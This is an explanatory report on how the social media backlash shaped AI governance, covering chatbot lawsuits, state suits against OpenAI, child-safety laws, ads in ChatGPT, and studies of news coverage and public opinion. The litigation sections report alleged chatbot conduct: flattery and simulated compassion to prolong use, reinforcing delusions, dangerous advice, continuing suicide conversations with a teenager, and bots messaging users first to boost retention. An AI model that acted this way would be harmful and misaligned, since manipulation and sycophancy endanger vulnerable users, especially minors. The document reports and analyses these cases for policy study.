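Belli draws a narrower lesson from his time at Twitter. American law never required social media companies to let outside researchers use their data, so several of them stopped doing it. The EU's Digital Services Act does require it, and Belli worked on the detailed rules in 2024. He wants outside checks on AI to have a similar legal basis.

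This proposal does not require anyone to decide in advance how dangerous chatbots are. It also addresses part of what went wrong with social media, where the companies held the evidence. Researchers still argue about what YouTube recommended in 2016 because nobody outside the company could record it properly at the time.

Mandatory audits can still be poor. Meta pays the official reviewer of its housing advertisements, who works from totals that Meta supplies, and Anthropic's draft would also let companies pay their evaluators. Chatbots are also hard to audit because the evidence consists of private conversations. Belli suggests that researchers may have to ask users to donate theirs. Users who agree may differ from those most at risk, since teenagers who hide conversations from their parents are unlikely to share them with researchers.

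### Keeping the light rules

Others conclude from the same history that Congress got it mostly right. Graham reminded the 2023 hearing that Congress had protected websites from lawsuits over their users' posts to let the internet flourish, and it did. Nobody in the 1990s could have written sensible rules for services that did not yet exist. Strict rules can also protect the largest companies, which can afford to comply. Altman and Marcus both raised this danger, although Altman ran one of the companies that would benefit.

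Research on social media supports a better argument for this side than its supporters usually make. If feeds polarised people less than senators believed, then Congress's failure to regulate them also did less harm than senators believed, and the promise not to repeat that failure is partly based on a mistake.

That argument covers only some of the harm. Facebook did let Kogan's app collect millions of people's data, and its software did show job advertisements to lopsided audiences. Graham mentioned the internet's success only to introduce his example of a mother who could not sue after her child's suicide. The internet grew under light rules, but that does not show that those rules caused the growth or that somewhat stricter ones would have prevented it.

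People who worry about catastrophe have a different objection. With social media, Congress could watch what happened and correct its mistakes by legislating later, although it mostly didn't. If an AI model helped someone release a deadly pathogen, a law passed afterwards would come too late for the victims, even if waiting had worked well for the internet.

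## Chatbot lawsuits and child safety laws

At the 2023 Senate hearing, Graham complained that a mother whose bullied child had died could not sue the social media company. Lawyers were already trying to change that without waiting for Congress, by arguing that a platform could be a badly designed product regardless of what its users posted. In 2026, lawsuits based on that argument won verdicts and a settlement worth billions of dollars. By then, some of the same lawyers and state attorneys general were using it against chatbots.

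### Suing over the design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what somebody else posted there. If a bully posts a threat on Instagram, the victim can sue the bully but usually not Instagram.

An early attempt to avoid Section 230 failed. In 2017 Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr after a former boyfriend used fake profiles to send more than a thousand men to his home and workplace. Herrick argued that the app was defective because it could not keep his abuser off. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2019, reasoning that his complaint was really about profiles written by another user.

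Plaintiffs had more success in a case over another event in 2017, a car crash in Wisconsin that killed three young men. Their car ran off the road at over 100 miles an hour, and one of them had been using a Snapchat filter that displayed his speed. The parents of two of the men argued that the filter encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously. In 2021 a different appeals court let them sue, because Snap had made the filter itself and its duty to design a safe product had nothing to do with publishing anyone's posts.

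Soon after Haugen's testimony, Matthew Bergman, who had spent his career suing asbestos companies, founded the Social Media Victims Law Center to bring such cases for children. By August 2026, Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap faced thousands of lawsuits from families, school districts and states, according to Reuters' *What's the latest in the trials* (2026).

These plaintiffs faced a difficulty because a feed keeps people scrolling by showing them other people's posts. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge overseeing the federal cases, ruled on each alleged defect separately. She let families sue over weak age checks, poor parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete, since a company could fix these without changing what it published. She ruled that Section 230 barred design claims about endless feeds, recommendation algorithms and the lack of default time limits, though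 families could still argue that the companies should have warned them. In Los Angeles, a state judge decided that a social media platform was not a "product", but allowed claims for ordinary negligence. The design theory survived, but in the federal cases it no longer directly covered engagement optimisation, which was what most people were angry about.

### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

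The first big test was the Los Angeles case of a young woman known as Kaley, who had used social media compulsively since she was a small child. On March 25, 2026, a jury blamed Meta and YouTube for her depression and anxiety and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages (Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Jurors assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. They found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn of the dangers, voting ten to two on every question, according to Good Morning America. The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July.

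New Mexico won a much larger penalty that month, $375 million, after a jury found that Meta had harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month. His order also restricted Meta's AI chatbots, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026), so a case about social media led to rules for chatbots as well.

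Twenty-nine other states had sued Meta in 2023. They argued that Meta had designed a dangerous product for young users, knew it was dangerous and lied about it, according to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (2026). The accusation of lying matters because a state can bring it under consumer protection law without proving what made any particular child ill. Four of the states went to trial in Oakland on August 18. Eight days later, Meta settled with nearly every state.

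AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion, including a separate agreement with Texas. The main agreement is worth up to $17.1 billion over ten years, but only $12 billion of that is guaranteed. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The terms in California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) include:

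- a two-hour daily limit for users under 18, which only a parent can lift
- a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., with the same exception
- no like counts or cosmetic surgery filters for minors
- the option of a feed that an algorithm has not personalised
- checks to identify users under 18, and an independent auditor

In its settlement with the states, Meta accepted default time limits, which Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that families could not sue over. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some observers worry courts would have struck down some of the settlement's terms if a law or a judge had imposed them. The states won more than their legal theory might have given them, but other plaintiffs cannot rely on the settlement because it sets no precedent.

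According to Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, Meta will pay the states most of the money that is not guaranteed, about $5.3 billion, only if YouTube and TikTok adopt some of the same changes and each pay about as much themselves. The daily limit would then fall to one hour. This condition addresses the problem that Harris and Raskin described in AI, where no company wants to hold back alone, but it also gives Meta a way to impose similar payments and changes on its competitors.

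Critics thought the settlement did not address the main problem. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, called the money "a rounding error" and said the deal did not disrupt personalisation, which drives Meta's business. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so even the full amount comes to less than 1% of that per year. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, compared the agreement to the Trojan horse because he thought it would steer the country towards letting the industry regulate itself. Both spoke a day after the announcement, in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026). *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes another objection, that the states must apparently keep the auditor's reports confidential. If so, parents and researchers will not learn whether the time limits work.

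Families' lawsuits continue. Meta and Snap settled during jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* and its earlier report on Meta. No higher court has yet decided whether the verdict for Kaley should stand.

### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent chatbot case in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. She sued Character Technologies, the company behind the service, and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders. Her lawyers said Character Technologies had designed the chatbot to seem like a real person and had offered it to children without adequate safeguards.

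When Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, it argued that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive a chatbot's output. It did not rely on Section 230. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to treat that output as speech at that stage. She let Garcia sue over the app as a product where her claims concerned defects such as poor age checks, rather than the ideas in the chatbot's output. The ruling was preliminary, and the case never reached a jury because Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026.

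Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later discussed suicide with it for months. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued. His parents also alleged that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o to release it before a Google product.

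OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid bypassing its safeguards. It also invoked Section 230. Like the EU's protection for platforms, Section 230 may not cover replies that a chatbot composes itself, as Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 Supreme Court hearing.

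The families' joint complaint in the federal social media cases and the Raines' complaint make similar claims:

| Claim | Against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube | Against OpenAI, in *Raine* |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Endless feeds, recommendations tuned for engagement, weak age checks and parental controls | Human-like sympathy, memory of earlier chats, flattery, no automatic end to talk of self-harm |
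| Failure to warn | Did not tell families about addiction and damage to mental health | Did not tell families about emotional dependence or the limits of the safeguards |
| Consumer protection | State laws against unfair or deceptive business practices | California's unfair competition law, partly for acting as a psychologist without a licence |
| Breach of a child protection law | Federal rules on children's data and on images of sexual abuse | No separate claim |
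| Wrongful death | Brought by some of the families | Brought by Adam's parents |

The plaintiffs' representatives are better evidence of a connection than the matching headings, which prove little by themselves because American lawyers routinely pair design claims with failure-to-warn claims when they sue over a dangerous product. Bergman's centre represented both Kaley and Garcia. Jain's group worked on the Garcia and Raine cases, and the Center for Humane Technology supported both families. In October 2026, Jain's group announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). The Raines' lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, runs a firm that helped win $650 million from Facebook for collecting users' face data without consent.

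The chatbot plaintiffs have more direct evidence than the social media plaintiffs. A family suing Instagram has to show that the arrangement of thousands of strangers' posts harmed their child, and Meta argued in Kaley's case that her troubles came from her home life. The Raines had a transcript, so a jury can read what ChatGPT told Adam, although the transcript does not show what he would have done without the chatbot.

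It also creates a new problem for the plaintiffs, because the chatbot's words are the most disturbing part of the case and the First Amendment may protect them. Lawyers invented the design theory to get around Section 230, but in chatbot cases they need it at least as much to get around the First Amendment.

### Nine states against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Altman as a defendant. *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026) called the suit a likely "playbook" for other plaintiffs. Two months later, Florida's attorney general refused to join the social media settlement with Meta because he thought it was too lenient.

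On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged people to harm themselves or others. As with Meta, they also accuse the company of misleading the public about safety.

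All eight states had joined the Meta settlement seven weeks earlier. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that many of the new claims echoed those against Meta, and that the states shared lawyers and long identical passages. This is some of the strongest evidence that the techlash shaped the response to AI, because the same officials used much the same legal argument against Meta and then OpenAI.

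The suits against OpenAI have narrower support so far than the action against Meta. Forty-two attorneys general took action against Meta in 2023, but only eight have sued OpenAI, and all except Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Some of the accusations against OpenAI, such as helping people plan mass shootings, have no close parallel in the Meta case.

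Some of the states' demands come from AI safety concerns that nobody would have raised about Instagram. The states want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values. It is hard to see how a judge could use a law against deceptive advertising to decide whether such a model is aligned.

OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, and said it would work with the states on rules that apply to the whole industry rather than to one company.

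A company can also escape liability by going bankrupt. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Disney opened the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, expects the technology to survive under its new licensee. Liability gives Meta and OpenAI a reason to be careful, but it is a weaker deterrent for a small company with few assets and a popular app.

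### How good is the evidence of harm?

Researchers have studied social media's effects on young people for over a decade and still disagree. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, though it accepted that some features can harm some children. Most studies compare heavy users with light users, and any difference between them may arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. In a 2018 experiment, economists paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that they became slightly happier, but the participants were adults.

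The juries could reach verdicts without settling that argument. Kaley's jurors had to decide whether two companies had been careless and had harmed one person. They could reasonably find that the companies had, even if the average teenager comes to no harm.

There is less research on chatbots than on social media, and almost none that tests cause and effect in minors. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how long to use it, so the loneliness may have come first. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning each week. This estimate doesn't establish that ChatGPT put them in danger, and a good reply could save some of them.

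*A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) cites Pew Research Center figures showing that 64% of American teenagers have used a chatbot and about 12% have turned to one for emotional support or advice. In another survey, most young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it helpful, but that is mildly reassuring at best, because chatbots tend to flatter their users.

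The individual cases are currently the best evidence against chatbots. They show that a widely used product sometimes responded terribly to a child in crisis. Nobody yet knows how often this happens, or whether chatbots prevent more deaths than they contribute to.

### Old tools for a new product

California passed the first major law, SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet people's social needs, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, including referring them to a crisis line. When they know a user is a minor, they must take steps to prevent sexual content and remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Governor Newsom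 signed SB 243 on the same day he vetoed a stricter bill, which he feared would amount to banning chatbots for minors.

Other states followed, and by August 2026 there were nearly 100 state bills on chatbots, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Congress has not passed a law. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed banning AI companions for minors and requiring companies to check users' ages. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits and turn off notifications. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test for such harm and publish the results.

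AI companies have also copied social media's tools. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, less than four years after releasing ChatGPT. It bans romantic chats and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user. Instagram got teen accounts only in 2024, 12 years after Meta bought it. Huamani and Ortutay suggest that AI companies moved faster because of the scrutiny social media had received. This is plausible, though OpenAI was facing lawsuits of its own.

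Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, thinks legislators are copying methods that have already failed. She argues that age checks force everyone to hand over more personal data, and that bans deprive children of useful tools. She also opposes mandatory time limits, warning labels and talk of "addiction". She proposes that parents mark a child's device once, so that apps can recognise young users without checking everyone's age, and that laws specifically address conversations about suicide. Techdirt's *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the age checks in the Meta settlement.

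There is some evidence that the voluntary tools worked badly on social media. In 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who later testified against the company in Oakland, and several academic researchers tested 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers. They judged that only eight worked fully and that 30 were ineffective or no longer existed. Meta disputed the findings. The findings are stronger evidence against trusting companies to build the tools properly than against the tools themselves. Ambrose prefers parental controls, but those also depend on companies making them work.

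In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had also campaigned for the social media settlement, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". Its testers found that the chatbot did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Such a referral is close to the minimum that California's law requires.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Huamani and Ortutay that a two-hour limit or an overnight block makes less sense for AI than for social media, because teenagers also use AI for tutoring and homework. Such restrictions could cut a student off halfway through an essay.

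Her point is an argument against rules that limit screen time. It is a much weaker argument against rules about what a chatbot does, such as a ban on romantic conversations with children or on claims to have feelings. But the same product can be both a homework helper and a companion. Adam Raine's conversations began as homework help, so a law that covered only "companion" apps might not have covered them. Lobbyists have therefore targeted the definitions in these laws. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their main products.

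Jonathan Haidt, the social psychologist whose book *The Anxious Generation* did much to spread alarm about phones, thinks AI is a bigger threat to children because they may become attached to chatbots and rely on them to think. Time limits would not do much about either problem, because a child can become attached to a chatbot in half an hour a day and have it write an essay in less than a minute.

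### Advertisements in ChatGPT

Altman called advertising a "last resort" in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, who used to run the Facebook app, to lead its consumer products. In February 2026 it began testing ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers, and not show them to minors or beside discussions of health or politics. It also promised not to sell conversations to advertisers.

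Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned as the test began. She published an essay in the New York Times titled *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.* She did not think advertising was immoral, and she expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules, but she worried about what would happen later. Facebook had once promised its users control over their data and a vote on its policies, but it stopped keeping those promises as its advertising business grew. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts because they believed it had nothing to sell them.

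Her argument rests on how advertising changes the value of a conversation. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same revenue whether they send ten messages or a thousand, and a thousand cost more to answer. With advertising, each extra conversation is another chance to earn money. This gives OpenAI a reason to prolong conversations, which Altman said in 2023 it did not have.

Companies without advertisements also face that temptation, because they still want users to come back. Character.AI depended mainly on subscriptions and investors, and it kept teenagers talking for hours. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message people first to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

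OpenAI's rule against advertising to minors removes the most obvious danger for children if OpenAI can identify them, which requires the age checks that Ambrose and Techdirt dislike. The rule is also only a company policy. Hitzig wanted independent oversight with real power over how OpenAI uses people's conversations, or other ways of paying for free access, such as charging businesses more. The Meta settlement offers little help because, as the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) points out, after years of litigation Meta will still earn nearly all its money by selling advertisers its users' attention.

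## What studies of news coverage and public opinion show

Some senators and attorneys general compared AI with social media on the record, but most journalists and members of the public did not, so researchers have looked for the techlash's effects in thousands of news articles and survey answers. Coverage of AI became more political and paid more attention to harm in the same years as the techlash, and Americans trusted Facebook less than any other organisation to develop AI. It is much harder to show that the techlash made anyone more worried about AI itself.

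### Counting risks in the news

Researchers usually use software to classify thousands of articles. In topic modelling, a program finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same articles and estimates how much of each article belongs to each group. The researchers choose the number of groups and name them, so two teams can get different topics from the same articles. In a dictionary count, which is simpler, researchers list words that indicate a subject, such as "surveillance" or "fake news", and the program marks every article that contains one. Neither method identifies what an article argues, so a story that praises software for detecting fake news counts the same as one that blames software for spreading it.

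Nguyen (2023), in *How news media frame data risks in their coverage of big data*, used both methods on 5,423 articles about AI or big data published between 2010 and 2021 in the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. Politics was the largest theme, with 36% of the articles, and it became more visible from 2016. The timing fits the usual date for the start of the techlash, but many of the political articles were about China, and its rivalry with the United States over AI has little to do with the backlash against social media.

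The dictionary covered four kinds of risk, and 47% of the articles about AI mentioned at least one. Bias appeared in 20.4% of them, surveillance in 20.0%, cybersecurity in 17.3%, and misinformation, the risk most closely tied to social media, in 8.3%. Social media addiction did not emerge as a category. Mentions of risk rose over the decade, then began to fall in 2020. In about 15% of cases, the risk word had no direct connection with AI or big data.

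Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, had already studied AI coverage in the same four publications. They found that the tone became more critical over time and that the number of articles mainly about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. AI coverage peaked in 2018 in their sample, but in 2021 in Nguyen's later one.

The two studies used different rules for selecting articles, so their samples contained very different mixes of publications. The New York Times supplied 15% of Nguyen and Hekman's articles but 58% of the AI articles in Nguyen's sample. The Guardian's share was 40% in the earlier study and 3% in the later one. The New York Times was also the most negative of the four publications by Nguyen and Hekman's measure. A change in tone from one year to the next could therefore be partly due to a change in the mix of publications.

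### Did 2018 change the coverage?

Human readers can judge what an article argues, but they can cover far fewer articles than software can. For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019), three graduate students coded 399 articles published in five American newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. Business was the most common main topic, and slightly more articles discussed benefits than risks.

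Ethics came up in 8.1% of the articles from 2017 and 26.8% of those from 2018, an increase from about 10 articles to about 38. The increase coincided with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but also with the Project Maven protests and *Gender Shades*, a study of bias in face analysis. Chuan and colleagues did not try to separate these possible causes. They also found that most articles that mentioned ethics only raised general questions, often in the introduction or the last paragraph. One of the articles mainly about ethics described how AI could help stop the illegal wildlife trade.

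Rocío Izar Oyarzun Peralta tested the effect of the scandal more directly in *'Algorithmic Bias' through the Media Lens* (2019), a master's thesis at the London School of Economics. The thesis compared articles about biased algorithms from the two and a half months before the Cambridge Analytica story broke with those from the two and a half months after. The 187 articles came from seven of the most popular British news sites and six technology publications.

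Coverage did not become significantly more critical in either group. The share of negative articles fell from 58% to 50% on the general news sites and rose from 52% to 54% in the technology press. Most of the articles published after the story broke did not mention Cambridge Analytica.

Coverage did change in some ways after the scandal. The general news sites published 50 articles on the subject, compared with 26 before it. The share of their articles that took a positive view fell by 19 percentage points, and the share that quoted politicians or officials rose by 30. In the technology press, the share discussing outside regulation rose by 19 points. Oyarzun Peralta counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, rather than the usual 5%. She also tested many differences, so one or two of these changes could easily be due to chance.

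The thesis used a small sample, so it could have missed a real change or found a false one. It had only 26 articles from the general news sites before the scandal, which gives the 58% figure a margin of error of about 19 points. It could also have missed a change because its searches picked up only articles that mentioned bias, while Cambridge Analytica was mainly a story about privacy and manipulation.

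### Facebook's feed and the future of humanity

The largest of these studies, Crépel and Cardon's *Robots vs algorithmes* (2022), gives the clearest picture of whether and how newspapers connected social media with AI. It covers 29,342 articles about AI and algorithms from 47 American and British newspapers between 2015 and 2019. Crépel and Cardon labelled 2,000 headlines by hand to train a program to recognise critical ones, and it found 2,091 articles whose headlines criticised some form of AI or algorithm. They then mapped which terms tended to appear together in those articles.

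The largest group, 22% of the critical articles, was about Facebook's feed, YouTube's recommendations, search engines and similar systems, and included Tufekci's article on YouTube as a "great radicalizer". The next largest, 18%, was about machines that might match or surpass human abilities, and included warnings of extinction. Both subjects came up fairly steadily over the five years.

These two groups lay at opposite ends of the map. Articles about everyday algorithms covered bias, surveillance, censorship and the spread of harmful content. Articles about the future described independent machines, often robots, that people might fail to control. By 2019, Russell was arguing that Facebook's feed was an early example of a machine with the wrong goal, but newspapers usually covered everyday algorithms and future machines as separate stories. The method exaggerates the separation somewhat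 because it assigned each article to a single group, even if the article discussed both subjects.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Sample | What the researchers counted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | 5,423 articles, 2010–2021 | Any mention of a listed risk | Rose, then fell from 2020 |
| Nguyen and Hekman | 3,098 articles, 2010–2021 | Articles mainly about governing AI | 2 in 2012, 84 in 2019 |
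| Chuan and colleagues | 399 articles, 2009–2018 | Any discussion of ethics | 8.1% in 2017, 26.8% in 2018 |
| Oyarzun Peralta | 187 articles, January–June 2018 | Negative articles about biased algorithms | No significant change |
| Crépel and Cardon | 29,342 articles, 2015–2019 | Critical headlines | Fairly stable, averaging 7.1% |

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers counted different things. An article about a new medical program that brings up privacy near the end mentions a risk, but its headline is not critical and its overall view may be favourable. Journalists could therefore mention risks and ethics far more often without writing a larger share of hostile articles.

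Crépel and Cardon found that the number of articles about AI and algorithms also rose, by 163% between 2015 and 2019. If the critical share stayed the same, a regular reader would have seen more than twice as many critical headlines about AI in 2019 as in 2015.

A comparison of early and late 2018 can detect only a sudden change. The techlash had been building since 2016, so journalists who had grown suspicious of technology companies would already have shown it in their coverage in January 2018. On this reading, the gradual rise Nguyen found is compatible with the lack of an abrupt change in Oyarzun Peralta's study, and Cambridge Analytica was one episode in a longer shift.

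That longer shift had other possible causes. Nguyen points out that mentions of risk increased as companies and governments used AI in more areas of life, which gave journalists more failures to report. News organisations also competed with Facebook and Google for advertising and depended on them for readers, so they had their own reasons to criticise the platforms. None of the five studies compares AI with another new technology that the techlash did not affect, which would be one way to separate these causes.

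### Coverage after ChatGPT

Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, used topic modelling and close reading to study 836 articles in English (October 2019 to July 2024) and 826 in Spanish (December 2020 to July 2024), both spanning the release of ChatGPT. They conclude that the main risk described in the news has changed. Coverage of big data focused mostly on surveillance and lost privacy, with Cambridge Analytica as the leading example. Coverage of AI still includes those worries but gives more prominence to machines that fabricate convincing falsehoods and machines that might surpass people or wipe them out.

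The fear of fabrication continues the techlash's complaints about fake news. The fear of extinction came from the field of AI safety, and the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter helped bring it into the news. According to Paganoni and Becerra, technology leaders dominated that discussion, and deeper criticism of social inequality was largely absent. The techlash's distrust of powerful companies had therefore not become the main theme in coverage of extinction, although Gebru and her colleagues had tried to introduce it.

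Paganoni and Becerra also suggest that companies may have started saying "AI" instead of "big data" partly because privacy scandals had tainted the older term. If so, the Cambridge Analytica scandal may briefly have helped AI's reputation, because the blame fell on "big data". Rapid progress in machine learning is a simpler explanation for the change.

Their evidence for a shift in risk is mostly interpretive. They used at most about 100 articles from each publication and do not report how often each risk appeared each year. The English articles begin well after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, so the comparison with earlier coverage relies on separate studies that each author had done before.

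### Whom Americans trusted with AI

In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2020) surveyed 2,000 American adults between June 6 and 14, 2018, about two months after Zuckerberg's Senate testimony. They asked how much confidence people had in various organisations to develop AI in the public interest. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers and in the US military, and 44% did in technology companies. Facebook came last, with more than four in ten saying they had no confidence in it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *US military trusted more than Google, Facebook to develop AI* (2019) reported that more than two-thirds distrusted Facebook with AI, counting those who had "not too much confidence".

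A pilot survey in July 2017, eight months before the Cambridge Analytica story broke, found that people already had much less confidence in Facebook than in other organisations to develop and regulate AI. The scandal was therefore not the only cause of this distrust. The pilot used volunteers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so its figures do not represent the whole country. Still, the result fits a loss of trust that began with the 2016 election or earlier.

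It is harder to tell whether these answers were about AI. Someone who dislikes Facebook will probably distrust it with AI, medical records or anything else. The answers show that people's distrust of Facebook extended to its work on AI, but not that it made them distrust AI in general.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked about 13 problems that AI might cause. Respondents considered all of them important. They rated threats to privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance and digital manipulation as both the most important and the most likely to affect large numbers of Americans within ten years. Zhang and Dafoe noted that the media were covering all four heavily at the time. Respondents rated as among the least likely the failure of critical AI systems, which the survey described as possibly killing at least 10% of humanity.

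In 2018, many Americans expected very capable machines soon. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Zhang and Dafoe worked, reported that the median respondent saw a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would outperform the typical person at almost every economically relevant task. Yet respondents were more concerned about the kinds of harm they were reading about in stories on technology companies. This is the best sign in the survey that the techlash affected how people saw AI's risks. But privacy, hacking and surveillance had worried people long before 2016, and a single survey cannot show whether they had become more worried.

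### What machine learning researchers thought

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports how 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences answered similar questions in autumn 2019. Those doing research in the United States trusted the US military much less than the public did, giving it 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with the public's 1.56. But like the public, the experts trusted Facebook less than any other American technology company.

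Machine learning researchers had relatively high trust in OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, so this distrust did not extend to the whole industry. They trusted Google even though critics were accusing its subsidiary YouTube of radicalising viewers. Many machine learning researchers had worked for these companies or had colleagues who did, so they may have judged the companies on more than the news.

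The experts' priorities only partly matched the concerns of the techlash, and manipulation was not among the five problems they considered most important. Those were bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance.

Support for AI safety research seems to have grown during the techlash. In 2019, 68% of surveyed researchers wanted the field to give it more priority, compared with 49% in a similar survey in 2016. However, the 2016 definition covered work aimed mainly at reducing risks instead of improving AI's abilities, while the 2019 definition covered making systems more robust and trustworthy, which almost any engineer would support. Machine learning had also advanced a great deal in those three years. Only 17% of the researchers invited in 2019 replied, and Zhang and colleagues did not ask the others why they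 hadn't.

### Does distrust of technology companies predict worry about AI?

If the techlash turned people against AI, those who most distrusted technology companies should also have been the most opposed to AI. Surveys had found this pattern with other technologies. For example, people who distrusted the food industry were more likely to oppose genetically modified food, and people with little confidence in the nanotechnology industry saw nanotechnology as riskier.

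Zhang and Dafoe found no detectable link between people's support for developing AI and their trust in companies to develop or manage it, after accounting for age, education, politics and other characteristics. They found no detectable link with trust in the government or international bodies either.

Of these surveys, this one comes closest to testing the techlash's effect, and it is evidence against a strong effect. But the test has several weaknesses. Zhang and Dafoe had not planned the analysis before they collected the data. They grouped Facebook with more trusted companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which may have hidden an effect of distrusting Facebook in particular. They also measured support for developing AI, which people can support while worrying a great deal about how companies will use it. Above all, the survey took place more than four years before ChatGPT, when few people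 had strong reasons to connect their feelings about technology companies with their feelings about AI.

More recent research has examined attitudes toward AI companies, but without isolating the influence of social media. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to examine support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. The possible predictors include trust in AI companies, trust in the government to control AI, trust in the technology itself, and perceptions of its risks. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) examined which Americans worry about AI. The main factors they name are experience with chatbots like ChatGPT, trust in science, gender, and whether a person prefers caution or unrestricted innovation; they do not include distrust of social media. Neither study tests whether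 people who turned against Facebook later turned against AI.

Even a strong association between the two attitudes would leave the cause uncertain. Some people distrust every large company and would probably have disliked both Facebook and OpenAI even without Cambridge Analytica. Fear of AI could also lead people to think worse of the social media feeds they have used for years.

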